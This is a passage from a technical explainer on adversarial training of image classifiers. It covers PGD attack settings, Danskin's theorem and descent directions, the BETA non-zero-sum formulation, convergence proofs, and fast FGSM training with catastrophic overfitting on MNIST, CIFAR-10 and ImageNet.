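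Isolated higher maxima do exist, so the strong reading of the first-order argument is false. The weaker reading is better supported, at least on the one PGD-trained network in the table, where the gap was 0.7 percentage points. The gap is unknown for the large CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues because exact solvers are too slow to run on them.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD under an ℓ2 budget gets close to a local optimum with high probability, if the network is wide enough and the budget and step size are small enough. The required width grows as the number of input values to the power 2.5. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, that is about 17 million units, ignoring constant factors. Even then, PGD may miss the strongest attack, because a local optimum is not necessarily the global one.

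### Results in 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, using 40 steps of 0.01. An ordinary network of the same design labelled 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but FGSM cut that to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network kept a clean accuracy of 98.8% and did far better under attack:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
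| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The robustness was specific to the training budget, and accuracy fell sharply once the attack went a little beyond 0.3.

MNIST is also an unusually easy case. The trained network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter compares a pixel with a threshold, and an attacker can't push a pixel over the threshold if it is darker by more than ε. This works well for digits, which are mostly pure black or pure white, but photographs have no such gap between dark and light. Mądry and colleagues also tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled that network on every test image, so thresholds alone don't explain the trained network's robustness.

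Mądry and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network described earlier with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same network trained on unaltered images reached 95.2% on clean images but only 3.5% under the attack. This was a large advance at the time, although they called the level of robustness "still far from satisfactory". Later tests with stronger attacks have lowered the 45.8% figure, and the corresponding one for MNIST, by one or two points.

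The same experiments show why they trained against PGD rather than FGSM. The CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM reached 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under seven steps of PGD.

### Larger networks

A network needs more capacity, roughly its number of adjustable parameters, to be robust than to be accurate. A robust network's decision boundary has to pass between boxes of width 2ε around the training images, rather than just between the images themselves, and this may require many more bends.

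Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a series of networks. The smallest had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and each later network doubled those sizes. The adversarial loss fell as the networks grew. The smallest networks learned to classify digits when trained on unaltered images, but training against PGD made them predict the same digit for every input.

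The min-max formula explains this collapse. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy loss of log 10, about 2.30, on every image, and no attacker can raise it. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.30 while still using the image, ignoring the image is the better solution to the min-max problem. The resulting network is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier, so low sensitivity to attack means little unless clean accuracy is checked too.

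For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide:

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Widening the adversarially trained network raised its accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 points but its robust accuracy by only 2.1. These four results suggest that width alone would improve robustness slowly, although Mądry and colleagues hoped that still larger networks would bring further gains.

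### What makes the attack stronger or weaker

PGD is a family of attacks whose strength varies a lot with the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss. These choices also interact.

The steps together must at least be long enough to cross the perturbation set. A random start may be at −ε when the best value is +ε, so the number of steps times the step size α should be at least 2ε. The MNIST training attack above falls short, since its 40 steps of 0.01 cover 0.4 and the set is 0.6 wide. With 100 steps the attack can cross the set, which may be partly why it lowered accuracy further. A typical current test, in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, enough to cross the set two and a half times.

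PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found this with classifiers that detect cyberattacks from tables of network data. Ten steps of 0.01 move a value by at most 0.1, so PGD never reached the edge of a budget of 0.3, while FGSM reached it in one step. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size grew, and at 0.05 and above it was stronger than FGSM.

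Beyond that minimum, extra steps often add little. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 on twelve robust image classifiers. On every classifier, the attack needed at most three steps for at least half of the images it fooled. On most of the other images, PGD ended up in a loop like the one between 0.3 and 0.5. With a fixed step size and no randomness after the start, a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat itself forever, so it is safe to stop. On one ImageNet network, stopping at the first repeat cut the total from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million and left the measured robust accuracy unchanged at 58.15%. On two of the twelve networks, loops rarely formed within 1,000 steps, and stopping early cut the number of steps by less than 2%.

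The best step size depends on the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried three fixed step sizes on dozens of published defences, with 100 steps and five restarts each. They also tested Auto-PGD, their own variant, which sets the step size automatically. Three of the networks show the range of results:

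| Network | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.8% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

The choice of step size hardly matters for the two networks trained against PGD, but a poor choice makes the third look almost four times as robust as it is. With a step of 2ε, projection leaves every pixel with a non-zero gradient at one end of its allowed range, so the attack jumps between corners of the allowed region. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search. It works well mainly where the defence has made the gradients misleading.

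Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. In the one-dimensional example, halving the step to 0.1 would end the alternation between 0.3 and 0.5, because a step from either point would then land on the peak. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the best single fixed-step version.

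Doldo and colleagues dispute even that advantage. They report that fixed-step PGD often matches or beats Auto-PGD. In one case, a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues kept 62.0% accuracy under fixed-step PGD and 69.4% under Auto-PGD, so the fixed-step attack was stronger. But Croce and Hein had tested the same network at the same budget and measured 61.9% with fixed-step PGD and 61.5% with Auto-PGD. The two teams' results nearly match for fixed-step PGD but differ by eight points for Auto-PGD, so the most likely explanation is the way Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD.

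Tao and colleagues replace the sign step with one that scales each pixel's change by the gradients accumulated over earlier steps, which restores the convergence guarantee that sign steps lack. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) extends this approach. However, when the loss has many peaks, the search may still converge to a low one.

Restarts help when the result depends on the starting point. On the MNIST network, 20 restarts lowered accuracy under the 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%. On seven CIFAR networks, Doldo and colleagues gained at most 0.34 points by jumping to a new random start after each loop. Restarts matter more where training has distorted the loss surface. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examines defences that add a penalty on the network's scores. Two of them made adversarial examples hard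 to find without removing them, so PGD with default settings overstated the networks' robustness. A more reliable test required many combinations of settings, with many restarts for each.

The choice of loss can matter more than all of these. Cross-entropy becomes almost flat when the network is very confident. If the correct label's score exceeds the others by 110, the other labels have probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is smaller than any positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so its sign is zero and PGD doesn't move. Multiplying all scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction.

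Croce and Hein found it in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left an accuracy of 78.9%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.3%. They then switched to the loss of Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct one. This loss has no such flat region, and PGD with steps of ε/4 cut the accuracy to 40.3%. Croce and Hein also proposed dividing that difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini and Wagner loss made the same attack slightly weaker, leaving an accuracy of 45.8% instead of 44.8%.

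## Does training on attacked inputs solve the min-max problem?

A strong attack addresses only the inner maximization. For the outer minimization, the training loop above finds a perturbation δ for each example, holds it fixed and takes a gradient step on the parameters θ. A small enough step lowers the loss at δ. But the attack chose δ for the old parameters, and under the new ones another perturbation may produce a higher loss than δ did before the step. The adversarial loss can therefore rise even though the loss at δ falls.

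### Danskin's theorem

For a single example, let φ(θ) be the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in the perturbation set S. The worst δ changes with θ, but a theorem Danskin proved in 1966 gives conditions under which one can ignore this change when computing the gradient of φ.

For example, suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the only parameter and the perturbation δ lies between −2 and 2. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, which gives a loss of 0.5. If θ falls to 0.9 while δ stays at 1, the loss falls to 0.4. An attacker who then moves to the new worst point, δ = 0.9, raises the loss to 0.405. The attacker gains only 0.005 because the loss is flat at its peak, and for smaller changes in θ, this gain shrinks much faster than the change in θ.

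The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, and the loss to have a gradient in θ that varies continuously with θ and δ. The slope of φ in any direction h is then

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* ranges over every perturbation that attains the largest loss. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. In that case the outer step is exact gradient descent on the example's adversarial loss.

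Real networks satisfy these conditions only in part. The least serious gap comes from ReLU units, which most networks use. These units pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, so the loss has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks take up no volume, so training should never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that covers such losses.

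The general version still needs a perturbation that attains the maximum, and PGD may return a lower local maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes a case where the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is zero at a suboptimal perturbation, so training stops even though the adversarial loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues suggested treating a local maximum as the true maximum over a smaller set around it. The training step then reduces the loss on the attack that PGD found, but it may not reduce the loss on worse perturbations elsewhere in S.

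*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maximisers. The proof uses whole sets of near-worst perturbations, whereas adversarial training normally uses one per example. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, and relies instead on evidence that such training works well in practice.

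### Two equally bad perturbations

The theorem also has a consequence that is easy to miss when several perturbations are equally bad. Suppose a network has two parameters, and perturbations A and B both attain the largest loss. The parameter gradient is (1, 0) at A and (−2, 1) at B. To first order, a step changes each loss by the dot product of the step with that gradient, and the adversarial loss follows whichever loss ends up higher:

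| Step | Change in loss at A | Change in loss at B | Change in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(1, 0), from training on A | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| −(−2, 1), from training on B | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| −(−0.5, 0.5), from the average gradient | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| −(0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training on either perturbation alone raises the adversarial loss, even though each one solves the inner problem exactly. Averaging the two gradients does not help. With a smaller learning rate, the loss still rises, but by less.

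This contradicts a corollary in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues, which states that if the gradient at a maximiser is not zero, a step against it lowers the adversarial loss φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The original proof shows only that φ rises along the gradient. If φ were smooth, it would then fall in the opposite direction, but a function with a kink can rise in both directions.

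Cevher's (2023) lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* illustrates this with the largest value of xδ for δ between −1 and 1, which is |x|. At x = 0, every δ is a maximiser. If we choose δ = 1, the gradient with respect to x is 1, so gradient descent steps to the left, but a step in either direction raises |x|.

The linear classifier from earlier can have the same problem. With weights (1.6, 0), input (0.5, 0.2), label +1 and a budget of 0.3, its worst-case margin is 0.32. Because the second weight is zero, changing the second input value has no effect on the margin, and PGD leaves that value where the random start put it. If the random start added 0.3 to it, a training step of 0.1 along the gradient of the margin gives weights of (1.62, 0.05) and lowers the worst-case margin to 0.319. If the random start left it unchanged, the same step gives (1.62, 0.02)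 and raises the worst-case margin to 0.322.

Training leads towards exact ties with different gradients when it lowers the highest peak until another is just as high. Such ties are rare among all possible θ. Danskin's theorem implies that φ is smooth at almost every θ, so a randomly chosen θ would have no such tie.

A large enough step can also raise the adversarial loss when A and B are nearly tied. Suppose A has a loss of 1.00 and B a loss of 0.97, with the same gradients as in the table. A step of 0.01 along −(1, 0) brings both losses to 0.99, which lowers the adversarial loss. Any step longer than 0.015 raises it above 1.00.

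Near-ties are common in practice. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times and found many distant peaks with similar losses, and Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* presents the same pattern. The harm depends on how often the parameter gradients at those peaks conflict as strongly as in the table, which neither source shows.

### A remedy, and how much it matters

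Latorre and colleagues proposed a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples for each input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts it to text classifiers, sets out the calculation:

1. Find M adversarial examples for each input in the batch.
2. For each of the M sets, compute the parameter gradient of the average loss over the batch.
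3. Mix the M gradients with weights that are not negative and sum to 1, choosing the weights that make the mixture as short as possible.
4. Step against the mixture, rescaled to length 1.

For A and B, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, which give 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), the last direction in the table. A small step against the shortest mixture always lowers all M losses, unless the mixture is zero. In that case, no direction lowers them all at once, as at the bottom of |x|. The method needs about M times as much computation for the attacks, and all M searches can still miss a maximiser.

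The experimental gains depend on the network. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and that training was more stable. Those networks used smooth units instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over the batch. With ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use, PGD training did better. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher, a co-author, told students that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

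The convex case may partly explain why adversarial training can work even though the corollary is false. If the adversarial loss is convex in θ, as it is for the linear classifier, a small enough step against the gradient at any maximiser brings θ closer to the best parameters, even if the step raises the loss. Training then converges if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex in θ, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that a method can work without lowering the loss at every step. The corollary's failure has not been shown to be a major cause of poor robustness.

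### Should the attacker maximise the training loss?

Latorre and Cevher also contributed to an objection about the loss. Robustness concerns classification error, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the predicted label becomes wrong and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent cannot use it. Networks train instead on cross-entropy, which is never below the error when divided by log 2.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that this substitution works for training the network but not for choosing the attack. Lowering an upper bound on the error far enough must also lower the error, but an attacker can raise the bound without causing an error.

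An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that causes an error. Suppose a classifier has four labels and the input is a picture of a dog. One allowed perturbation gives "dog" a probability of 0.26 and the other labels 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 1.35. Another allowed perturbation gives "dog" 0.49 and one other label 0.51. The prediction is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71, so the attacker chooses the first perturbation. This can't happen with two labels, because cross-entropy then rises exactly when the wrong label becomes more probable.

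Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees" on robustness. As explained earlier, a worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 on an input still rules out any error on it. Their objection matters when the loss stays above that level, as it does for many CIFAR-10 images.

Their alternative keeps cross-entropy for the network and gives the attacker the margin from the Carlini and Wagner loss, computed separately for each wrong label j:

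M_j(δ) = score of wrong label j − score of correct label y

The attacker looks for the label j and the perturbation δ that maximise this margin. If the maximum is positive, x + δ is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Maximising the margin is therefore equivalent to maximising the error, but the margin has useful gradients and the error does not. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker and the defender now have different objectives. The maximisation problem is still non-concave, so a gradient attack can miss an adversarial example.

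Robey and colleagues' algorithm, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong label, projecting onto the perturbation set after each step, and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Training then takes an ordinary cross-entropy step at that perturbation. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, so ten steps per label take 90 gradient computations, compared with ten for PGD.

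They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested each with FGSM, two versions of PGD, BETA and Auto-PGD. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, both for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the last one:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
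|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The large difference is at the last checkpoint, where the PGD-trained network shows robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy on test data late in training. Robey and colleagues attribute this overfitting to training with the wrong attack objective. At the best checkpoint, BETA with the same number of steps gains only 0.7 points and uses about nine times as much computation for its attacks. Stopping PGD training at the right moment therefore gives most of the benefit.

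BETA is also a strong test of trained networks. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, its 30-step version came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, which used more steps and restarts. But a 30-step version of Auto-PGD that, like BETA, targets wrong labels matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. These results support searching label by label more than BETA in particular. On the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack was slightly stronger than an attack on the margin, so the mismatch between loss and error does not always weaken PGD. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), still describes the mismatch as a fundamental flaw.

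### How exact does the inner step need to be?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured how close an attack is to finishing its search. Their criterion, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), is the further rise in loss that the current gradient g predicts if the attacker moves to the best point of the perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ budget it equals

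ε‖g‖₁ − δ · g

Suppose ε is 0.3, g is (3, −1) and δ is (0.3, 0.1). The first value of δ is already at its best limit, but the second could still decrease by 0.4, for a predicted gain of 0.4. The formula gives the same result, 0.3 × 4 − 0.8 = 0.4. At δ = (0.3, −0.3) it gives zero. A zero means only that no further gain is predicted from the gradient, so the attack may still be at a local maximum where the loss is low.

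Wang and colleagues found that networks were more robust when this gap was small late in training, but that a larger gap early on could help. Replacing PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data improved the final result. They suggest that very strong attacks at the start may push a network towards overly complex features.

They therefore stopped each PGD search once its gap fell below a limit, and lowered that limit steadily to zero during training. On the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.7%. Accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner loss rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

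Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem for this method. After T steps, the average squared length of the adversarial loss's gradient is, in expectation, at most

4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2κ²c/μ

Here σ measures the noise in the batch gradient, L is a smoothness constant, Δ is how far the starting loss is above the minimum, and κ measures how quickly the parameter gradient changes with the input. The first term halves when T becomes four times as large. The second term comes from the attack's remaining gap c and does not depend on T, so longer training cannot make up for an inexact attack.

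The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the loss is strongly concave inside the perturbation set, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the last constant μ. Such a loss has exactly one peak, so there are no ties and Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient. But Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks around each test image they examined. Concavity is more plausible when the allowed perturbations are very small, but robustness is also less useful there. Even when the assumptions hold, the result is only a point where the gradient is small, and the adversarial loss there may still be high.

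### Other convergence results

*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) treats a network's layers as successive moments in time and obtains a bound with a similar structure. One term shrinks with more training, and another remains because the attacker takes only finitely many steps.

Results for very wide networks don't require a single peak. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proved that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss on sufficiently wide ReLU networks. Zhang and colleagues credit a first step to *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao and colleagues, 2019). They reduced the required width and running time from exponential to polynomial. Their proof relies on parameters staying near their random starting values, where a wide network can already approximate a sharp step.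 The proof explains how training can fit the attacked training data, but a low training loss doesn't guarantee robustness on new images.

Gu and Guo approximated the discrete training steps with a continuous random process, using a stochastic differential equation. In their approximation, adversarial training lowers the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the input gradient. The penalty grows with the number of attack steps and gives a direct reason why the network becomes less sensitive to its input. Over a fixed training time, the approximation's error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

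Gu and Guo proved that the process converges exponentially fast to a single probability distribution over parameters. This convergence does not show how low the adversarial loss is under that distribution. The proof assumes smooth losses and a force that pulls very large parameters back towards zero, such as a penalty on large weights. They also replace the strict budget with a penalty on large perturbations. Their algorithm applies one shared perturbation to the whole batch, which is a much weaker attack than PGD on each image.

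Two 2026 papers still make strong assumptions about the inner problem. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* uses strong concavity to obtain a unique maximiser before applying Danskin's theorem. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* allows a non-concave inner problem but assumes a procedure that returns its global maximum. If the procedure is only approximate, its average error adds to the bound.

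*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) combines gradient steps with comparisons of the loss at random nearby points. For smooth problems, its analysis rules out certain false solutions, including points where the attack is not a local maximum of the loss. This is progress on a weakness of gradient methods, but the paper's method still aims for local solutions, so a stronger attack may exist elsewhere in the perturbation set.

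### The measured fall in loss

The best evidence that adversarial training works is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on PGD-attacked training examples fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply each time they reduced the learning rate.

The interaction between the two steps could cause part of that pattern. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* compares the steps to two players who take turns making their best response. In the |x| example, a learning rate of 0.2 takes x from 0.1 to −0.1, and the attacker's next response sends it back. The loss stays at 0.1 until the learning rate falls. But ordinary training also shows sudden drops when the learning rate falls, so we can't identify the cause from the curves alone.

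A falling curve can also mean that the attack has become weaker, as with the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network that had no robustness to PGD. For PGD training, the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues is a better check. It found a small gap on an MNIST network, which suggests that most of that network's robustness was real.

These measurements don't show how far the trained network is from the best possible one. Some evidence suggests that the outer problem is harder than ordinary training. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports larger and more variable parameter gradients, which slow standard stochastic gradient descent. *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* traces part of the difficulty to the attack. In its simplified model, a multi-step attack exponentially increases the influence of examples that already have large gradients, so a few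 inputs can dominate an update.

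## Can a cheaper attack replace PGD during training?

Training against a seven-step PGD attack takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed one epoch (a pass through the training data) on CIFAR-10. It took 13 seconds with one gradient computation per batch, 25 seconds with two and 105 seconds with eight. On the same hardware, the original code of Mądry and colleagues took 83 hours to train one network.

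FGSM would cut the eight gradient computations to two, one for the attack and one for the parameters. But the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained with FGSM had no robustness to PGD.

### Why training with FGSM failed

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. The trained network was more accurate on FGSM images (86% to 89%, depending on the attack budget) than on clean ones (76.6%).

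They called the cause label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about that label. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1), FGSM shifts every input labelled +1 by (−ε, +ε) and every input labelled −1 by (+ε, −ε). A more flexible network can learn to recognise the shift and infer the label from it, whatever else the image shows. The effect disappeared with attacks that didn't use the correct label and with multi-step attacks, probably because multi-step perturbations are less predictable.

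Kurakin and colleagues therefore switched to a one-step attack that moves each image towards the label the network considers least likely. Accuracy on attacked images was then 73% to 75%, slightly below the 77.6% on clean images, as expected without label leaking. But label leaking was only part of the problem, because a multi-step version of the same attack, with a budget of 8/255, still cut accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

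Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a more basic fault in the objective. One-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the point FGSM picks. That loss can be small because the network is robust, or because the network's loss curves so sharply around each image that the gradient there doesn't point toward a strong attack. Minimizing it therefore doesn't favor the robust network.

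Their measurements on the ImageNet network suggest that training had found the second solution. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the one-step-trained network. One-step attacks computed on the trained network gave an error rate of 26.6%, but attacks transferred from an undefended network gave 36.3%. An attacker with full access should do better than one without, so this is a clear case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist.

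Tramèr and colleagues responded by generating some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not distort. This made ImageNet classifiers much more resistant to transfer attacks, but the method was not designed to withstand white-box attacks.

### Two cheaper schemes

Shafahi and colleagues (2019) proposed "free" adversarial training. A single backward pass can give the gradient with respect to both the image and the parameters, so their method uses it for both steps:

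```
δ ← 0
for each batch of examples (x, y):
    repeat m times:
        g, h ← gradients of L(θ, x + δ, y)
               with respect to x and θ, from one backward pass
        δ ← δ + ε · sign(g), clipped to [−ε, ε]
        θ ← θ − η · h
```

The method uses each batch m times in a row and makes m times fewer passes through the data, so it takes the same total computation as ordinary training for the same nominal number of epochs. But the attack is slightly outdated, because each δ is computed with the parameters before their last update. On the first repeat, δ also comes from the previous batch of images.

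With m = 8 and a budget of 8/255, free training reached 46.3% accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10, about the same as the original PGD-trained network. It took 11 hours on Wong and colleagues' hardware, compared with 83 hours for PGD training.

Wong and colleagues wondered why this worked when FGSM training didn't. A perturbation left over from other images is hardly a good attack, so they suspected that it helped simply by not being zero. They went back to FGSM and gave it a random start:

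```
for each batch of examples (x, y):
    δ ← random point in [−ε, ε]
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to x
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g), clipped to [−ε, ε]
    h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η · h
```

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
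|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from the previous batch's δ | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

The method worked with any non-zero start, as long as the step was not too large. Tramèr's group had already tried a random start, but with a narrower range of starting points and a smaller step. When Wong and colleagues repeated that version on MNIST, its robust accuracy averaged 35% and varied widely between runs, while their own version averaged 86% and hardly varied.

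"Fast is better than free" describes its method as just as effective as PGD training. That overstates the result, because the PGD network's robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher in the same experiment. The method reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, but mostly because of a faster training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same improvements, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so changing the attack alone made training less than three times as fast.

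On ImageNet, random-start FGSM took 12 hours and free training took 52. Both reached about 43% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255. With a budget of 4/255, free training was slightly more robust (31.1% against 30.2%), and its clean accuracy was five points higher.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a sudden collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained against a one-step attack is reasonably robust to PGD for many epochs. Then its accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, while its accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises.

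Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 25 batches during FGSM training. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and most of the fall took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose at the same time, so someone watching only clean accuracy and the training loss would think training was going well. A weak PGD attack can be just as misleading, since accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness to ten steps.

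The most common explanation is that the loss stops being close to linear inside the perturbation set, so FGSM's single long step misses the peak. In the earlier one-value example, the peak was at δ = 0.4, but FGSM stepped past it to δ = 1. Training at δ = 1 lowers the loss there without necessarily lowering the peak. Once the loss has this shape, more FGSM training can reduce the loss at δ = 1 further.

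Several experiments support this account. Wong and colleagues found that the PGD perturbations that fooled a collapsed network tended to lie in the interior of the perturbation set, whereas those for one that had not collapsed were mostly near the set's edge. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for one of 2/255. Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found in 2016 that networks trained with a single fixed budget became robust only to that budget, so they drew a random budget for each image.

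Some training images contribute more to collapse than others. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their input gradients. When they used a step size of 14/255 to cause a collapse, the loss became distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest gradients. Networks trained only on large-gradient images also collapsed at smaller step sizes than networks trained on small-gradient ones.

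To find the cause, Pan compared the weights of collapsed networks with a running average of those weights over recent training steps, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The collapsed weights didn't have a lower training loss than the averaged ones. This fits the argument of Tramèr and colleagues that robust and non-robust solutions satisfy the objective equally well. Pan also suggests that random noise in training moves the weights away from the robust solution. This is less convincing for plain FGSM, since he finds that the weights drift persistently in one direction during FGSM training.

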